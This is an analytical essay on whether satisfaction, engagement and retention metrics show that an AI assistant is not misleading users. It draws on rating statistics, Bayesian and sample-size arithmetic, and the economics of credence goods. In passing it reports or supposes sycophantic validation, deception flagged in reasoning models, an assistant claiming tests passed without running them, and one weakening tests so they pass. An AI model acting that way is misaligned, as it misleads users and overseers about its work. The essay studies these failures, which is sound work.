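# Whether engagement and satisfaction metrics show that an AI assistant is not misleading its users

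## What satisfaction, engagement and retention measure, and what counts as misleading

Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use satisfaction, engagement and retention metrics to judge how the product is doing. Satisfaction metrics record how users say they feel about an answer or the whole product. Engagement metrics record how much they use the product. Retention is the share of a group of users who are still active after a set period. When these numbers are high, people might infer that the assistant isn't misleading its users, because users are happy with it and keep coming back.

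OpenAI explains in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it tracks how regularly people return, and takes their return as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It did not equate usefulness with honesty, which is a stronger claim. Inferring honesty as well seems a small step, since few people would knowingly go back to an adviser who kept telling them false things. How far that inference is justified depends first on what the metrics record.

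### Ratings, surveys and choices

*Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people give feedback to chatbots, separates explicit feedback, such as ratings and corrections, from implicit feedback, which a company derives from behaviour such as clicks, skips and time spent on a page. The most familiar form of explicit feedback is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. When a user clicks one under a response in Microsoft's Copilot, a pane opens where they can describe what they liked or what went wrong. An employer's IT administrator can turn these buttons off.

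Very few users click to rate an assistant's answers. Rating interrupts their work and does almost nothing to get the task done. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) followed 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google over nine weeks. Of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, about 200, or 0.6%, received a thumb rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart emoji. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a mainstream Chinese assistant and found 65 explicit dislikes, along with 10,337 cases of users repeating a request and 4,773 of users rewording one. The low number of dislikes is therefore poor evidence that users had few problems.

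Research chatbots can get ratings from a larger share of users. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that 31% of one such bot's users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down at least once. But when paid judges reviewed a sample of the messages that users hadn't rated, they found only 82.5% of them good, so more than one in six of the sampled messages was poor and had drawn no rating.

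The users who do rate are not a random sample either. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found that 86% of a sample of about 60,000 rated messages got a thumbs up. That does not mean 86% of users were content. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), who used the equivalent data for Anthropic's Claude, warn that rated conversations differ from ordinary traffic and may over-represent problematic ones.

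Surveys are more direct. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) describes a chatbot competition that asked users one question at the end of a conversation, which was how much they wanted to talk to the bot again, on a scale from 1 to 5. Fewer than half of the conversations got a score, because the other users had already quit. The scores did not correlate with the explicit positive and negative feedback that users gave.

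In a side-by-side choice, the company shows a user two answers to the same message and asks which is better. This gives a cleaner comparison than thumbs ratings do, but it only shows which answer the user preferred, even if both are misleading. Hong and colleagues add that people normally see one answer at a time, so their choices between two may not match how they behave in ordinary use.

A company can also guess at satisfaction from what the user types next. Chatterji and colleagues had a language model label each follow-up message as a sign of a good interaction, a bad one or neither, and by July 2025 the good ones outnumbered the bad by more than four to one. The labels are unreliable, though. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.14 against the majority view of human labellers, who scored only 0.20 with one another.

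All of these measures record a perception. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this about their own measure, which scored the mood of developers' messages. They note that a user may be frustrated by a correct response they don't understand, or satisfied with a "plausible but subtly incorrect one".

### Use and return

Engagement is easier to count than satisfaction because users don't have to rate anything. Chatterji and colleagues report that in July 2025, 700 million weekly active users were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. These users are accounts and devices, so the number of people is somewhat lower. But messages are hard to interpret. In the Google data, conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. A failing assistant can generate more messages than a working one, which may be one reason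 to prefer measuring whether users return over how many messages they send.

Retention is measured for a cohort, a group of people who began using a product in the same period. *PPDL* (2026), a paper on forecasting retention, uses day-N retention, the share of a day's new users who are active N days later. Plotting this share for every N gives a retention curve. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), which follows hospital staff using an AI search tool, uses a monthly version, the share of the cohort who used the tool at least once in a given later month.

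Suppose 200 people first use an assistant in January.

| Month | Active members of the cohort | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| January (month 0) | 200 | 100% |
| February (month 1) | 120 | 60% |
| March (month 2) | 90 | 45% |
| April (month 3) | 100 | 50% |

The curve rises in April because 30 people who skipped March came back, and the monthly definition does not require activity in between. A stricter definition counts only people who were active in all three later months, so if 60 of the 200 were, retention is 30%. If 150 came back at least once, a looser definition that counts all of them gives 75%. Retention for the same 200 people can correctly be reported as 30%, 50% or 75%, depending on the definition.

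Real retention figures vary just as widely. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) tracked accounts for twelve weeks after they first tried a given language model. Among experienced accounts, 47.2% used the model again at some point in those weeks, but only 6.9% were still active in the twelfth. *State of AI* (2026) studied OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, and found that about 40% of users in the most loyal cohorts stayed into the fifth month.

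Ratings and retention are weakly correlated. Han and colleagues defined a retained user of Meta AI as one active between days 8 and 14 after the first day of use. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts a person gave on day one was associated with 8% higher odds of being retained. An increase of that size would raise a 30% chance of being retained to just under 32%.

Companies use all these measures to choose between versions of an assistant. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions to randomly chosen users and compares the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use as the measures the company looks at in such tests before a release.

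### Misleading, deception and their neighbours

To mislead someone is to leave them with a false belief that matters to them, whatever the cause. An assistant can do this by saying something false, by leaving something out, through selective emphasis, or by sounding more certain than the evidence allows. Giving a user the wrong date for a tax return is misleading in this sense, unlike getting the date of a medieval battle wrong in small talk.

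Deception is a narrower concept, and researchers disagree about how to define it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition by Ward and colleagues, in which a deceiver intentionally causes another's decision or action and the other believes something false. Under this definition, an observer infers intention from behaviour, and the deceiver need not lie, since true statements or a strategic omission can also deceive. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, defines deception without reference to intention, by whether the system's output leads people to false beliefs and then to actions that benefit the system.

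In this report, misleading someone counts as deception when the false belief serves the speaker's aim or, for a trained model, when training rewarded answers that produce such beliefs. This definition doesn't require deciding whether a model has aims.

An honest error is a false statement with no such aim or reward behind it. It often misleads, but not when the user notices it. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or independent judgment. It misleads to the extent that the user takes it at face value. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does, and it can be done without misleading them, as when a doctor uses good evidence to talk a patient out of taking a useless supplement.

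Someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the assistant says yes, without qualification, when they are not. If the user believes it, the answer misleads. Whether it also deceives depends on how the model came to give it. If the model lacked the relevant knowledge, the factual error is an honest one. But if training rewarded confident answers because raters found them convincing, the confidence is deceptive even though the factual error is not.

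Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks if the rent is low for the area. The assistant correctly says that it is, but doesn't mention the clause that doubles the rent after six months. Every sentence in the answer is true, yet the tenant comes away believing that the flat is cheap. Since any answer leaves out a great deal, an omission should count as misleading only if the missing fact would have overturned the belief the user was about to act on, as the clause would have here.

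Praise for a weak business plan is harder to classify, because "an exciting idea with real potential" makes no checkable claim. If the figures in the plan plainly don't add up, the praise is sycophantic. It misleads a founder who concludes that the business is sound, but not one who asked for a pep talk and took it as one. It is also deception if the model learned to praise because convincing people that their work was good earned it high ratings.

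A coding assistant might also report that all tests passed when it never ran them. Of the four cases, this is the most likely to be deception, because the user's belief that the job is done is what earns approval. But the assistant might have misread the log of an earlier run. A user who ships the broken code can't tell which happened, and neither can anyone counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

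That is why effects on users matter more here than intent. Ratings and retention are traces of users' experience, so if they are evidence of anything in this area, it is of what happened to users. The patient who mixes the two medicines is in the same danger whatever produced the flat yes. (American consumer law takes a similar line, and asks what a message is likely to make reasonable people believe.)

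Sharma and colleagues also judge by outcomes. They looked at 7,200 Claude conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. The most common mechanism was sycophantic validation of what the user already believed, followed by false precision about things nobody could know. Outright fabrication was rare, which suggests that a search for plain falsehoods would miss most of these cases. The study is limited to potential distortion, since a transcript seldom shows what the user came to believe.

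### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the inference from good metrics to an assistant that does not mislead needs five premises.

1. Users whom the assistant misleads notice it, often enough and soon enough to react.
2. Misleading answers please users no more than honest ones do. A falsehood that goes unnoticed therefore earns no bonus in ratings or use.
3. Users who notice that the assistant has misled them give it lower ratings.
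4. Dissatisfied users leave, so their discontent shows up in engagement and retention.
5. Nobody has shaped the assistant to score well on these same metrics, either by training it on them or by releasing whichever version scored best.

If all five premises hold, a company with high and steady scores has good reason to think that its assistant misleads few people. A false belief would affect those scores when users notice it and then give lower ratings or leave. The second premise is needed because some users never find out that they were misled, and their ratings count as much as anyone's. The fifth premise, which concerns how developers make assistants, needs some explanation.

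### How human ratings enter training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant, and human judgment comes in here. For the original ChatGPT, OpenAI had trainers write sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative responses by quality, and the company fitted a reward model to the rankings. A reward model of this sort, also known as a preference model, takes a conversation and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. In the usual form, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers give the probability that a person picks A:

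$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the preference model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either. A lead of one point means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of two means 88%. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The preference model is used in place of people because they could never read so many answers. It reproduces their preferences, including a preference for claims they had no means of checking.

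Ratings can come from users as well as paid trainers. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples from Meta AI to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart, and used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. Training also uses signals other than ratings. OpenAI considers whether answers are correct and safe, and Sharma and colleagues note that developers now generate much training data from written principles, though human feedback remains central. Developers can also change which signals they use. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the update was too sycophantic.

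## How much a high score should change one's mind

Each of the five premises can hold to some degree, so a high score may be evidence of honesty without proving it. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the observation is not evidence, because it was equally likely either way.

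### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a reviewer believes there is a 30% chance that a new assistant is misleading, in the sense that it misleads users often enough to matter, and a 70% chance that it is honest. Suppose also that 90% of honest assistants get high satisfaction scores, and so do 80% of misleading ones. These figures are invented, but they show how the calculation works. The likelihood ratio in favour of honesty is 0.90 divided by 0.80, or 1.125. If the new assistant then gets a high score, Bayes' rule gives the revised chance that it is misleading:

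$$P(\text{misleading} \mid \text{high}) = \frac{0.30 \times 0.80}{0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.24}{0.87} \approx 27.6\%$$

Of 1,000 such assistants, 300 are misleading, and 240 of those get high scores. Of the 700 honest ones, 630 also get high scores, so 240 of the 870 high scorers are misleading. A high score therefore lowers the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an assistant is misleading from 30% to 27.6%.

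A high score is very weak evidence that an assistant is honest. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) uses the conventional threshold of 10 for "strong evidence" in its method for tracking an assistant's quality. A likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of honesty would cut a reviewer's estimate of the probability that the assistant is misleading from 30% to about 4%. But if 90% of honest assistants score high, the ratio reaches 10 only if at most 9% of misleading ones do.

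Weak evidence can add up. Twenty independent high scores, each with a ratio of 1.125, would together pass the threshold of 10. But monthly scores for the same assistant are far from independent, because they come largely from the same users, who tend to miss the same things each month. If nobody noticed in January that the assistant was wrong about tax, February's high score adds very little evidence.

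The reviewer would have learned more from a low score. In the example, 10% of honest assistants and 20% of misleading ones score low, so a low score would raise the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the assistant is misleading from 30% to 46%.

The difference arises because high scores are common whether or not an assistant misleads. As long as 80% of misleading assistants score high, the ratio for a high score can't exceed 1.25, even if every honest assistant scores high as well. The ratio for a low score has no such ceiling. If only 1% of honest assistants scored low, a single low score would raise the reviewer's probability that the assistant misleads from 30% to 90%. In practice, honest assistants also get low scores for other reasons, such as slow answers or needless refusals, and the more often that happens, the weaker the evidence a low score provides.

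### A model of one answer

The 80% figure for misleading assistants is an assumption. Whether misleading users lowers an assistant's score at all depends on how users rate misleading answers.

Suppose an honest answer pleases a share *a* of the users who receive it. A misleading answer pleases a share *b* of the users who don't notice that it is misleading, and a share *c* of those who do. If a share *d* of misled users notice, the misleading answer pleases this share overall:

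$$(1 - d)\,b + d\,c = b - d(b - c)$$

Subtracting this from *a* gives the amount by which misleading lowers the score:

$$a - b + d(b - c)$$

The first part, *a* − *b*, is negative if misleading answers are more pleasing than honest ones while they go unnoticed. An answer might be more pleasing because it flatters the user or leaves out an awkward caveat. The second part is the penalty from users who notice. Misleading lowers the score only if the penalty is larger than the bonus, which requires

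$$d > \frac{b - a}{b - c}$$

If *a* = 0.80, *b* = 0.85 and *c* = 0.30, a misleading answer is slightly more popular than an honest one when users don't notice that it is misleading, and much less popular when they do. The threshold is 0.05 divided by 0.55, so misleading users raises the score unless more than about 9% of them notice.

| Misled users who notice | Score of a misleading answer | Compared with an honest answer (80%) |
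|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.0% | 5.0 points higher |
| 10% | 79.5% | 0.5 points lower |
| 20% | 74.0% | 6.0 points lower |
| 50% | 57.5% | 22.5 points lower |
| 100% | 30.0% | 50.0 points lower |

The first three premises are that *d* is large, that *b* is no greater than *a*, and that *c* is well below *a*. If *b* equals *a*, the threshold is zero and any noticing lowers the score. If users who notice are more forgiving, so that *c* is 0.60 instead of 0.30, the threshold rises to 20%. If *c* stays at 0.30 but the bonus is ten points instead of five, the threshold is about 17%.

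Misled users also have to notice the problem before they rate. Suppose an assistant calls a flat cheap and the tenant discovers a rent increase six months later. The tenant will have given any thumbs-up long before, and is unlikely to go back and change it. For thumbs ratings, *d* is therefore the share who notice within minutes. It can be higher for retention, because users have more time to find out.

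Below the threshold, misleading answers outscore honest ones, so a high score makes it slightly more likely that the assistant is misleading. Ratings of Claude are at least consistent with *b* being above *a* and *c* below it. Sharma and colleagues found a higher share of thumbs-up than average in conversations where users had adopted false beliefs, and a much lower share where users had acted on the assistant's advice in ways they often regretted.

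### Rare harms in a large average

Even when users notice misleading answers, those answers lower the average score only in proportion to how common they are. Suppose an assistant misleads in 1% of conversations and half of those users notice. Under the model, each misleading answer scores 22.5 points below an honest one, so the average over all conversations falls by 1% of 22.5 points, or about 0.2 percentage points.

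To detect that, a company could run an A/B test between this version and one that never misleads. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) gives a widely used rule of thumb for the number of ratings needed in each arm, meaning from the users of each version:

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the difference to detect and σ² is the variance of a single rating. For a rating that is either up or down, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of thumbs-up. The 16 allows a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none, and gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. With *p* = 0.80 and δ = 0.00225, the formula gives

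$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.80 \times 0.20}{0.00225^2} \approx 506{,}000$$

So the company needs roughly 500,000 ratings per arm. If users rate 0.6% of answers, as developers did with Google's coding assistant, it must serve about 84 million answers in each arm. ChatGPT, which handles 18 billion messages a week, could do this in a day, but most companies couldn't. The formula also assumes that ratings are independent, so the company needs even more of them if some users rate many times.

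Rarer harms take far more ratings to detect. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) notes that the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If the assistant misleads in 0.1% of conversations instead of 1%, the company needs a hundred times as many ratings, or about 50 million per arm.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's safety tests, gives some evidence of how common such answers are. A monitor that read models' reasoning in conversations representative of ordinary use flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier model, and about 2.1% of responses from the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, and some of the cases were minor. In a separate check, 81% of the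 monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations.

The gap between the two models is 2.7 percentage points. If every flagged response misled its user and half of those users noticed, the more honest model would gain about 0.6 points in average satisfaction. Around 70,000 ratings per model would be enough to detect that gain. But the models differ in speed, style and ability, and any of these could easily shift the average by more than 0.6 points, so someone who saw only the satisfaction scores couldn't tell which model deceived its users less often.

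Newer models make fewer errors. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes things up, fell from 12.2% to 4.2% in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Rates in ordinary use may differ a lot from these. If they were the same, and half of the affected users noticed, the improvement would raise satisfaction by just under two points.

The most serious cases are much rarer than that. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of 1.5 million Claude conversations. They calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. Under the same assumptions as before, such conversations would lower average satisfaction by less than 0.02 points, and a company would need nearly 90 million ratings per arm to detect the change.

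These conversations cluster in a few subjects, so companies can reduce the dilution by measuring satisfaction separately for each subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations, the figure was below 1%. An overall average therefore gives a lot of weight to a subject where the problem is rare. If a company looked only at conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and if all of that 8% were misleading and half of the affected users noticed, satisfaction there would drop by 1.8 points. An experiment would need only about 8,000 ratings per arm to detect that drop.

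### Who rates and who is left

The calculations so far assume that the few users who rate are typical of all users. But Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco write that ratings come mostly from users with strong feelings, and more often from dissatisfied users than satisfied ones. They cite one deployed system where 34% of ratings were positive, but the corrected estimate of its quality was 83%.

A small difference in how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings can produce a gap between the share of users who are satisfied and the share of ratings that are positive. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users leave a rating compared with 5% of dissatisfied ones. Out of 10,000 users, 80 leave a thumbs-up and 100 leave a thumbs-down, so only 44% of the ratings are positive.

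The bias can also run in the other direction, and the ratings alone don't show which way it runs. Of the rated ChatGPT messages described earlier, 86% got a thumbs-up. That would mean about 97% of all users were satisfied if dissatisfied users were five times as likely to rate, but only about 55% if satisfied users were five times as likely to.

Companies can correct for some of the bias from selective rating. Morandi and Viswanathan group conversations by topic, estimate satisfaction within each group, and weight the groups by their true share of traffic. They tested the method on a public dataset by simulating users who rate selectively. The plain average of the ratings was 25 to 43 percentage points off. Their best version was 4 to 13 points off, but it needed rough figures for how often users give a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up. Versions without that information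 were 22 to 33 points off.

Even a four-point error is far larger than the 0.2 points at stake in the earlier example. Also, the correction only estimates how many answers users would rate as satisfactory, and that count includes misleading answers that users don't notice.

Selection in who leaves ratings is less of a problem when a company compares two versions, provided the same sort of users rate both. It can even reduce the number of ratings needed. If dissatisfied users are five times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, complaints about misleading answers make up a larger share of the ratings, and the company needs about 330,000 ratings per version instead of the 500,000.

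Evidence from online shopping is fairly encouraging too. *When and Why Do Buyers Rate in Online Markets?* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2021) argues that eBay buyers rate when a purchase turns out much better or worse than they expected. Average ratings still reflected buyers' reported experiences rather well, unless expectations were extreme. However, a user who gets a misleading answer that looks like every other answer has no surprise to report, unlike a buyer who opens a parcel and finds the wrong shoes.

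Measures of use don't depend on who chooses to leave a rating, but they can rise when a product gets worse. Kohavi et al. (2012) describe a bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, that showed users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% because people searched again when their first attempt failed. Revenue rose too, so the broken version looked better on the company's main measures of progress.

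The damage does show up over time. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) explain in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that worse search results increase searching in the short term but also drive more users away, which hurts the company in the long term. This is a reason to trust long tests over short ones. Short tests also over-represent heavy users, who are more likely to turn up in any given week. Wang et al. (2019) show that doubling the length of a test usually only halves this bias.

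Longer tests introduce survivorship bias, because users who leave stop contributing data. Suppose 800 of an assistant's 1,000 users are satisfied in January. By June, 100 of the 200 dissatisfied users have quit, along with 40 of the satisfied ones. Of the 860 who remain, 760 are satisfied, so satisfaction has risen from 80% to 88% without anyone changing their mind. If the 100 quit because they found out the assistant had misled them, their leaving raised its score.

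The remedy is to keep track of everyone who started. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) compares the problem to patients dropping out of a clinical trial, and proposes recording whether each user appeared in each period and counting their activity as zero when they didn't. This works for engagement, since a user who has left sends no messages, but not for satisfaction, because nobody knows what rating that user would have given. A company can at least report satisfaction and retention together. In the example, seeing 88% satisfaction next to 86% retention would prompt someone to ask why 140 people left.

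### When high scores are good evidence

A high score deserves a good deal of trust under some conditions, the most important being that users can check the answers. Someone who asks for a formula to add up a column of known figures finds out within seconds whether it works. Suppose an assistant gives misleading answers to 20% of such requests and 90% of those users notice. Under the model, its score is about 71%, compared with 80% for an honest assistant. A few hundred ratings for each are enough to tell them apart, so if an assistant matched the honest one's score over thousands of ratings, that would be strong evidence that it wasn't misleading users at anything near that rate.

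The company needs to compare the score with that of an honest assistant, or at least with a known baseline. A score of 80% on its own could come from an honest assistant doing a hard job or a misleading one doing an easy job. If two versions mislead users equally often, an A/B test between them will show no difference.

Users can also tell a company things that automated checks miss. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that language models resolved 9% to 32% more cases when they took users' feedback into account. Other language models that judged the results often preferred the answers written without the feedback, even though those resolved fewer cases. The result supports listening to users who have spotted a problem, but it does not show how many users never notice one.

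Repeated use gives users more chances to notice that an assistant is misleading them. If a user has a 5% chance of noticing each misleading answer, the chance of noticing at least one in twenty is 64%. This makes retention stronger evidence, since one such discovery can end a user's trust in everything the assistant told them before. But if 1% of conversations contain a misleading answer, a user needs about 2,000 conversations to encounter twenty. And a user who knows too little about pensions to spot one false claim about them will probably miss later ones too.

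A high score is stronger evidence that an assistant is not misleading its users when they can also use a competing assistant. A person who asks both the same question and gets conflicting answers learns that at least one is wrong, so users are more likely to notice errors. Users can also switch, so their decision to stay means more than it would if the only alternative were no assistant at all. It means less if both assistants make the same mistakes, as they may well do if they learned from similar data.

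The metrics are most useful when they fall suddenly. When a company compares an assistant with its own recent past, the users, their tasks and their rating habits stay roughly the same, which removes many of the innocent explanations for a low score. If satisfaction has stayed close to 80% for a year and drops to 76% in the week after an update, something has probably gone wrong. The cause may be slower answers or a broken feature, so someone has to read the conversations to find out. A steady score is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. If an assistant has misled people at the same rate since its launch, the effect is already included in the 80% and causes no drop.

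## Whether misled users notice

Misled users can only mark an answer down or leave if they notice that something is wrong, which depends mainly on whether they can check the answer. Economists have studied the same problem in shopping since the 1970s, because sellers have less reason to be honest about things buyers can't check.

### What a user can check

*Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restates a distinction Nelson first drew in 1970 between search and experience qualities. Buyers can judge a search quality, such as the style of a dress, before they pay. They learn about an experience quality, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only by using the product. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them.

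Repairs are a typical credence good. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, explain that the owner of a broken-down car doesn't know what repair it needs. If the car still won't start afterwards, the owner knows the mechanic did too little. But if it runs, the mechanic may have replaced an engine that only needed adjusting, or charged for work nobody did, and the owner can't tell.

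The requests that people make to an AI assistant vary in the same way.

| Request | What the user can find out, and when | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Make a letter friendlier | Whether the tone is right, on reading it | Whether another version would have worked better |
| Write a short program | Whether it runs, within minutes | Whether it fails on unusual data |
| Recommend a restaurant | Whether dinner was good, that evening | Whether the place next door was better |
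| Explain a rash | Whether it cleared up, within weeks | Whether the explanation was right |
| Say whether a contract clause is enforceable | Often nothing, unless there is a dispute | Whether it is enforceable |

The tone of a letter is a search quality. Whether a program runs is an experience quality, although users find out so quickly that the distinction hardly matters. The accuracy of medical and legal explanations is mostly a credence quality. But a single answer can contain claims of several kinds. Someone who follows a tip to "the best Thai restaurant in town" finds out whether the food was good, but not whether the restaurant is the best in town.

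Nelson makes a similar point about Pepto-Bismol. Buyers can rely on the claim that it is for upset stomachs, because a company that sold them something else under that description would lose their repeat business. They learn nothing from the claim that it is the "most soothing" remedy, since its makers would have reason to say so even if it were the least soothing.

Sellers can also get away with some exaggeration about things that buyers can check. Nelson's example is a shop that oversells its goods in an advertisement. Customers see the truth when they arrive, but they have already made the journey, and a small disappointment won't send them to another shop. For users of an assistant, the effort of checking plays the same role as the journey. If it takes ten minutes to open a cited report and find the right page, a user may reasonably not bother, and the claim is then no safer than one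 that nobody could check.

### Repeat purchase as a discipline

People usually trust a product with loyal customers because a seller who cheats them loses their future business. Nelson considers this the main control buyers have over experience qualities. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines when the threat of losing that business is enough to make sellers keep their promises. It shows that a higher price can help, because a seller who makes a good profit on each sale has more to lose when a customer doesn't come back.

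Suppose a company could save $1 per user by doing less to make its assistant accurate, and expects to earn another $50 from each user who stays. If every user noticed the decline and left, the company would lose $50 for every $1 it saved. The saving is worthwhile only if fewer than 2% of users notice and leave. For an assistant that writes spreadsheet formulas, far more than 2% would probably notice. For one that explains pension rules, quite possibly fewer would, and then the company could save the money and keep nearly all of its customers.

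Sellers of credence goods seem to take advantage of customers who can't check. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study of seven major operations, which found that an ordinary person was a third more likely to have one than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. The gap is what one would expect if doctors recognise unnecessary operations, though they may also differ from other patients in how much surgery they need. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also cite a US Department of Transportation survey, which estimated that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Many of those customers were presumably satisfied, since their cars worked.

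### How worthless products keep their customers

Customers can even stay loyal to a product that does nothing. *The market for quacks* (Spiegler, 2006) models a market in which several quacks sell treatments that don't change patients' chances of recovery. Rational patients would buy nothing, but Spiegler assumes that patients judge by anecdote, and so the quacks find customers.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose half of all people with a bad back recover within a month, whatever they do. A patient hears one story about someone who had a treatment and one about someone who didn't, and buys the treatment if the first person recovered and the second did not. That happens 25% of the time. If five quacks offer different treatments and the patient hears one story about each, at least one story is a success 97% of the time. The untreated person fails to recover half the time, so about 48%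 of patients buy a treatment.

In this version, a single quack does best with a condition that clears up about half the time. Just 9% of patients would buy if only 10% of people recover, because there are few success stories, or if 90% do, because the untreated person has probably recovered too. Five quacks do best when only about 30% of people recover, because at least one of the five stories is still likely to be a success, and the untreated person is less likely to have recovered. About 58% of patients then want a treatment. In Spiegler's full model, where quacks also compete on price, the patients' loss likewise doesn't simply rise or fall with the recovery rate or the number of quacks. When the quacks can choose what to offer, they make their treatments as different as possible, which weakens price competition. Spiegler concludes that ordinary competition policy may not help as long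 as patients reason from anecdotes.

Many of the problems that people bring to an assistant, such as colds, low moods and babies who won't sleep, tend to improve on their own. Someone who follows useless advice about one of these will often see an improvement and can't know what would have happened without it, so even a careful user may conclude that the advice worked.

A second model, in *Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017), replaces the quacks with people who sell guesses about horse races. A customer recalls one past race, checks who named the winner, and pays the cheapest of those forecasters. Customers can also guess for themselves for free. Suppose ten horses run and five forecasters each name a different one. One of the five is right in half of all races, and the customer's own guess is wrong nine times out of ten, so 45% of customers pay a forecaster,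 at a price equal to the full value of a correct prediction.

With at least twenty forecasters, competition drives the price to zero and customers lose nothing, even though the forecasts are still guesses. Many AI assistants are also free, but the harm from a misleading answer comes mostly from what people do after believing it, and price competition doesn't reduce that harm.

More data would protect customers from these mistakes, since anyone who saw thousands of races would realise that the forecasters were guessing. But Spiegler also describes a mistake that no amount of data would correct. In the example, half of all people are healthy, whether or not they take a certain supplement. A blood marker is abnormal only in people who are unhealthy and don't take the supplement, so taking it corrects the marker without improving anyone's health. A dieter wrongly believes that the marker determines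 health.

If half the population takes the supplement, two-thirds of people with a normal marker are healthy, and nobody with an abnormal marker is. Everyone who takes the supplement has a normal marker, compared with half of those who don't. The dieter therefore concludes that the supplement raises the chance of being healthy from 33% to 67%, when the chance is 50% with or without the supplement.

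Users can be misled without noticing when they judge an answer by a sign of quality that the assistant can produce without the quality itself. For example, programmers trust code that passes its tests because such code usually works. If an assistant makes the tests pass by weakening them, the programmer sees the usual sign of success and has no reason to look further. Precise figures and a confident tone can similarly mislead users who have learned from experience that people who talk that way tend to know their subject.

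Spiegler quotes the economists Banerjee and Duflo on a related bias in medicine. Patients who get better after a shot of antibiotics tend to credit the shot, even if the illness would have passed anyway. If the doctor does nothing and they get better, they don't credit the doctor. An assistant that correctly tells someone to wait a week may therefore get less credit than one that recommends a useless remedy.

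Troesken (2010) reports in *The Elasticity of Demand with Respect to Product Failures* that the trade in quack medicines flourished for more than 150 years, which is long enough to show that customers do not always eventually realize they have been misled.

### False beliefs and regret in conversations with Claude

The most direct evidence about AI assistants comes from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed two sets of conversations with Claude. They used 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 to estimate how common various harms were. They used a second set, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025, to see how users rated conversations involving those harms.

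To protect users' privacy, language models, not people, read the conversations. A small model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, which left about 110,000 of the 1.5 million. A larger model then graded each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" for its potential to distort the user's value judgments, actions or beliefs about reality. In one example of moderate potential to distort beliefs, a user describes ordinary forgetfulness and the assistant repeatedly says it could very well be ADHD. In a severe example, a user who plans to invest their life savings claims to predict Bitcoin's price from the phases of the moon, and the assistant calls this a possible "genuine edge".

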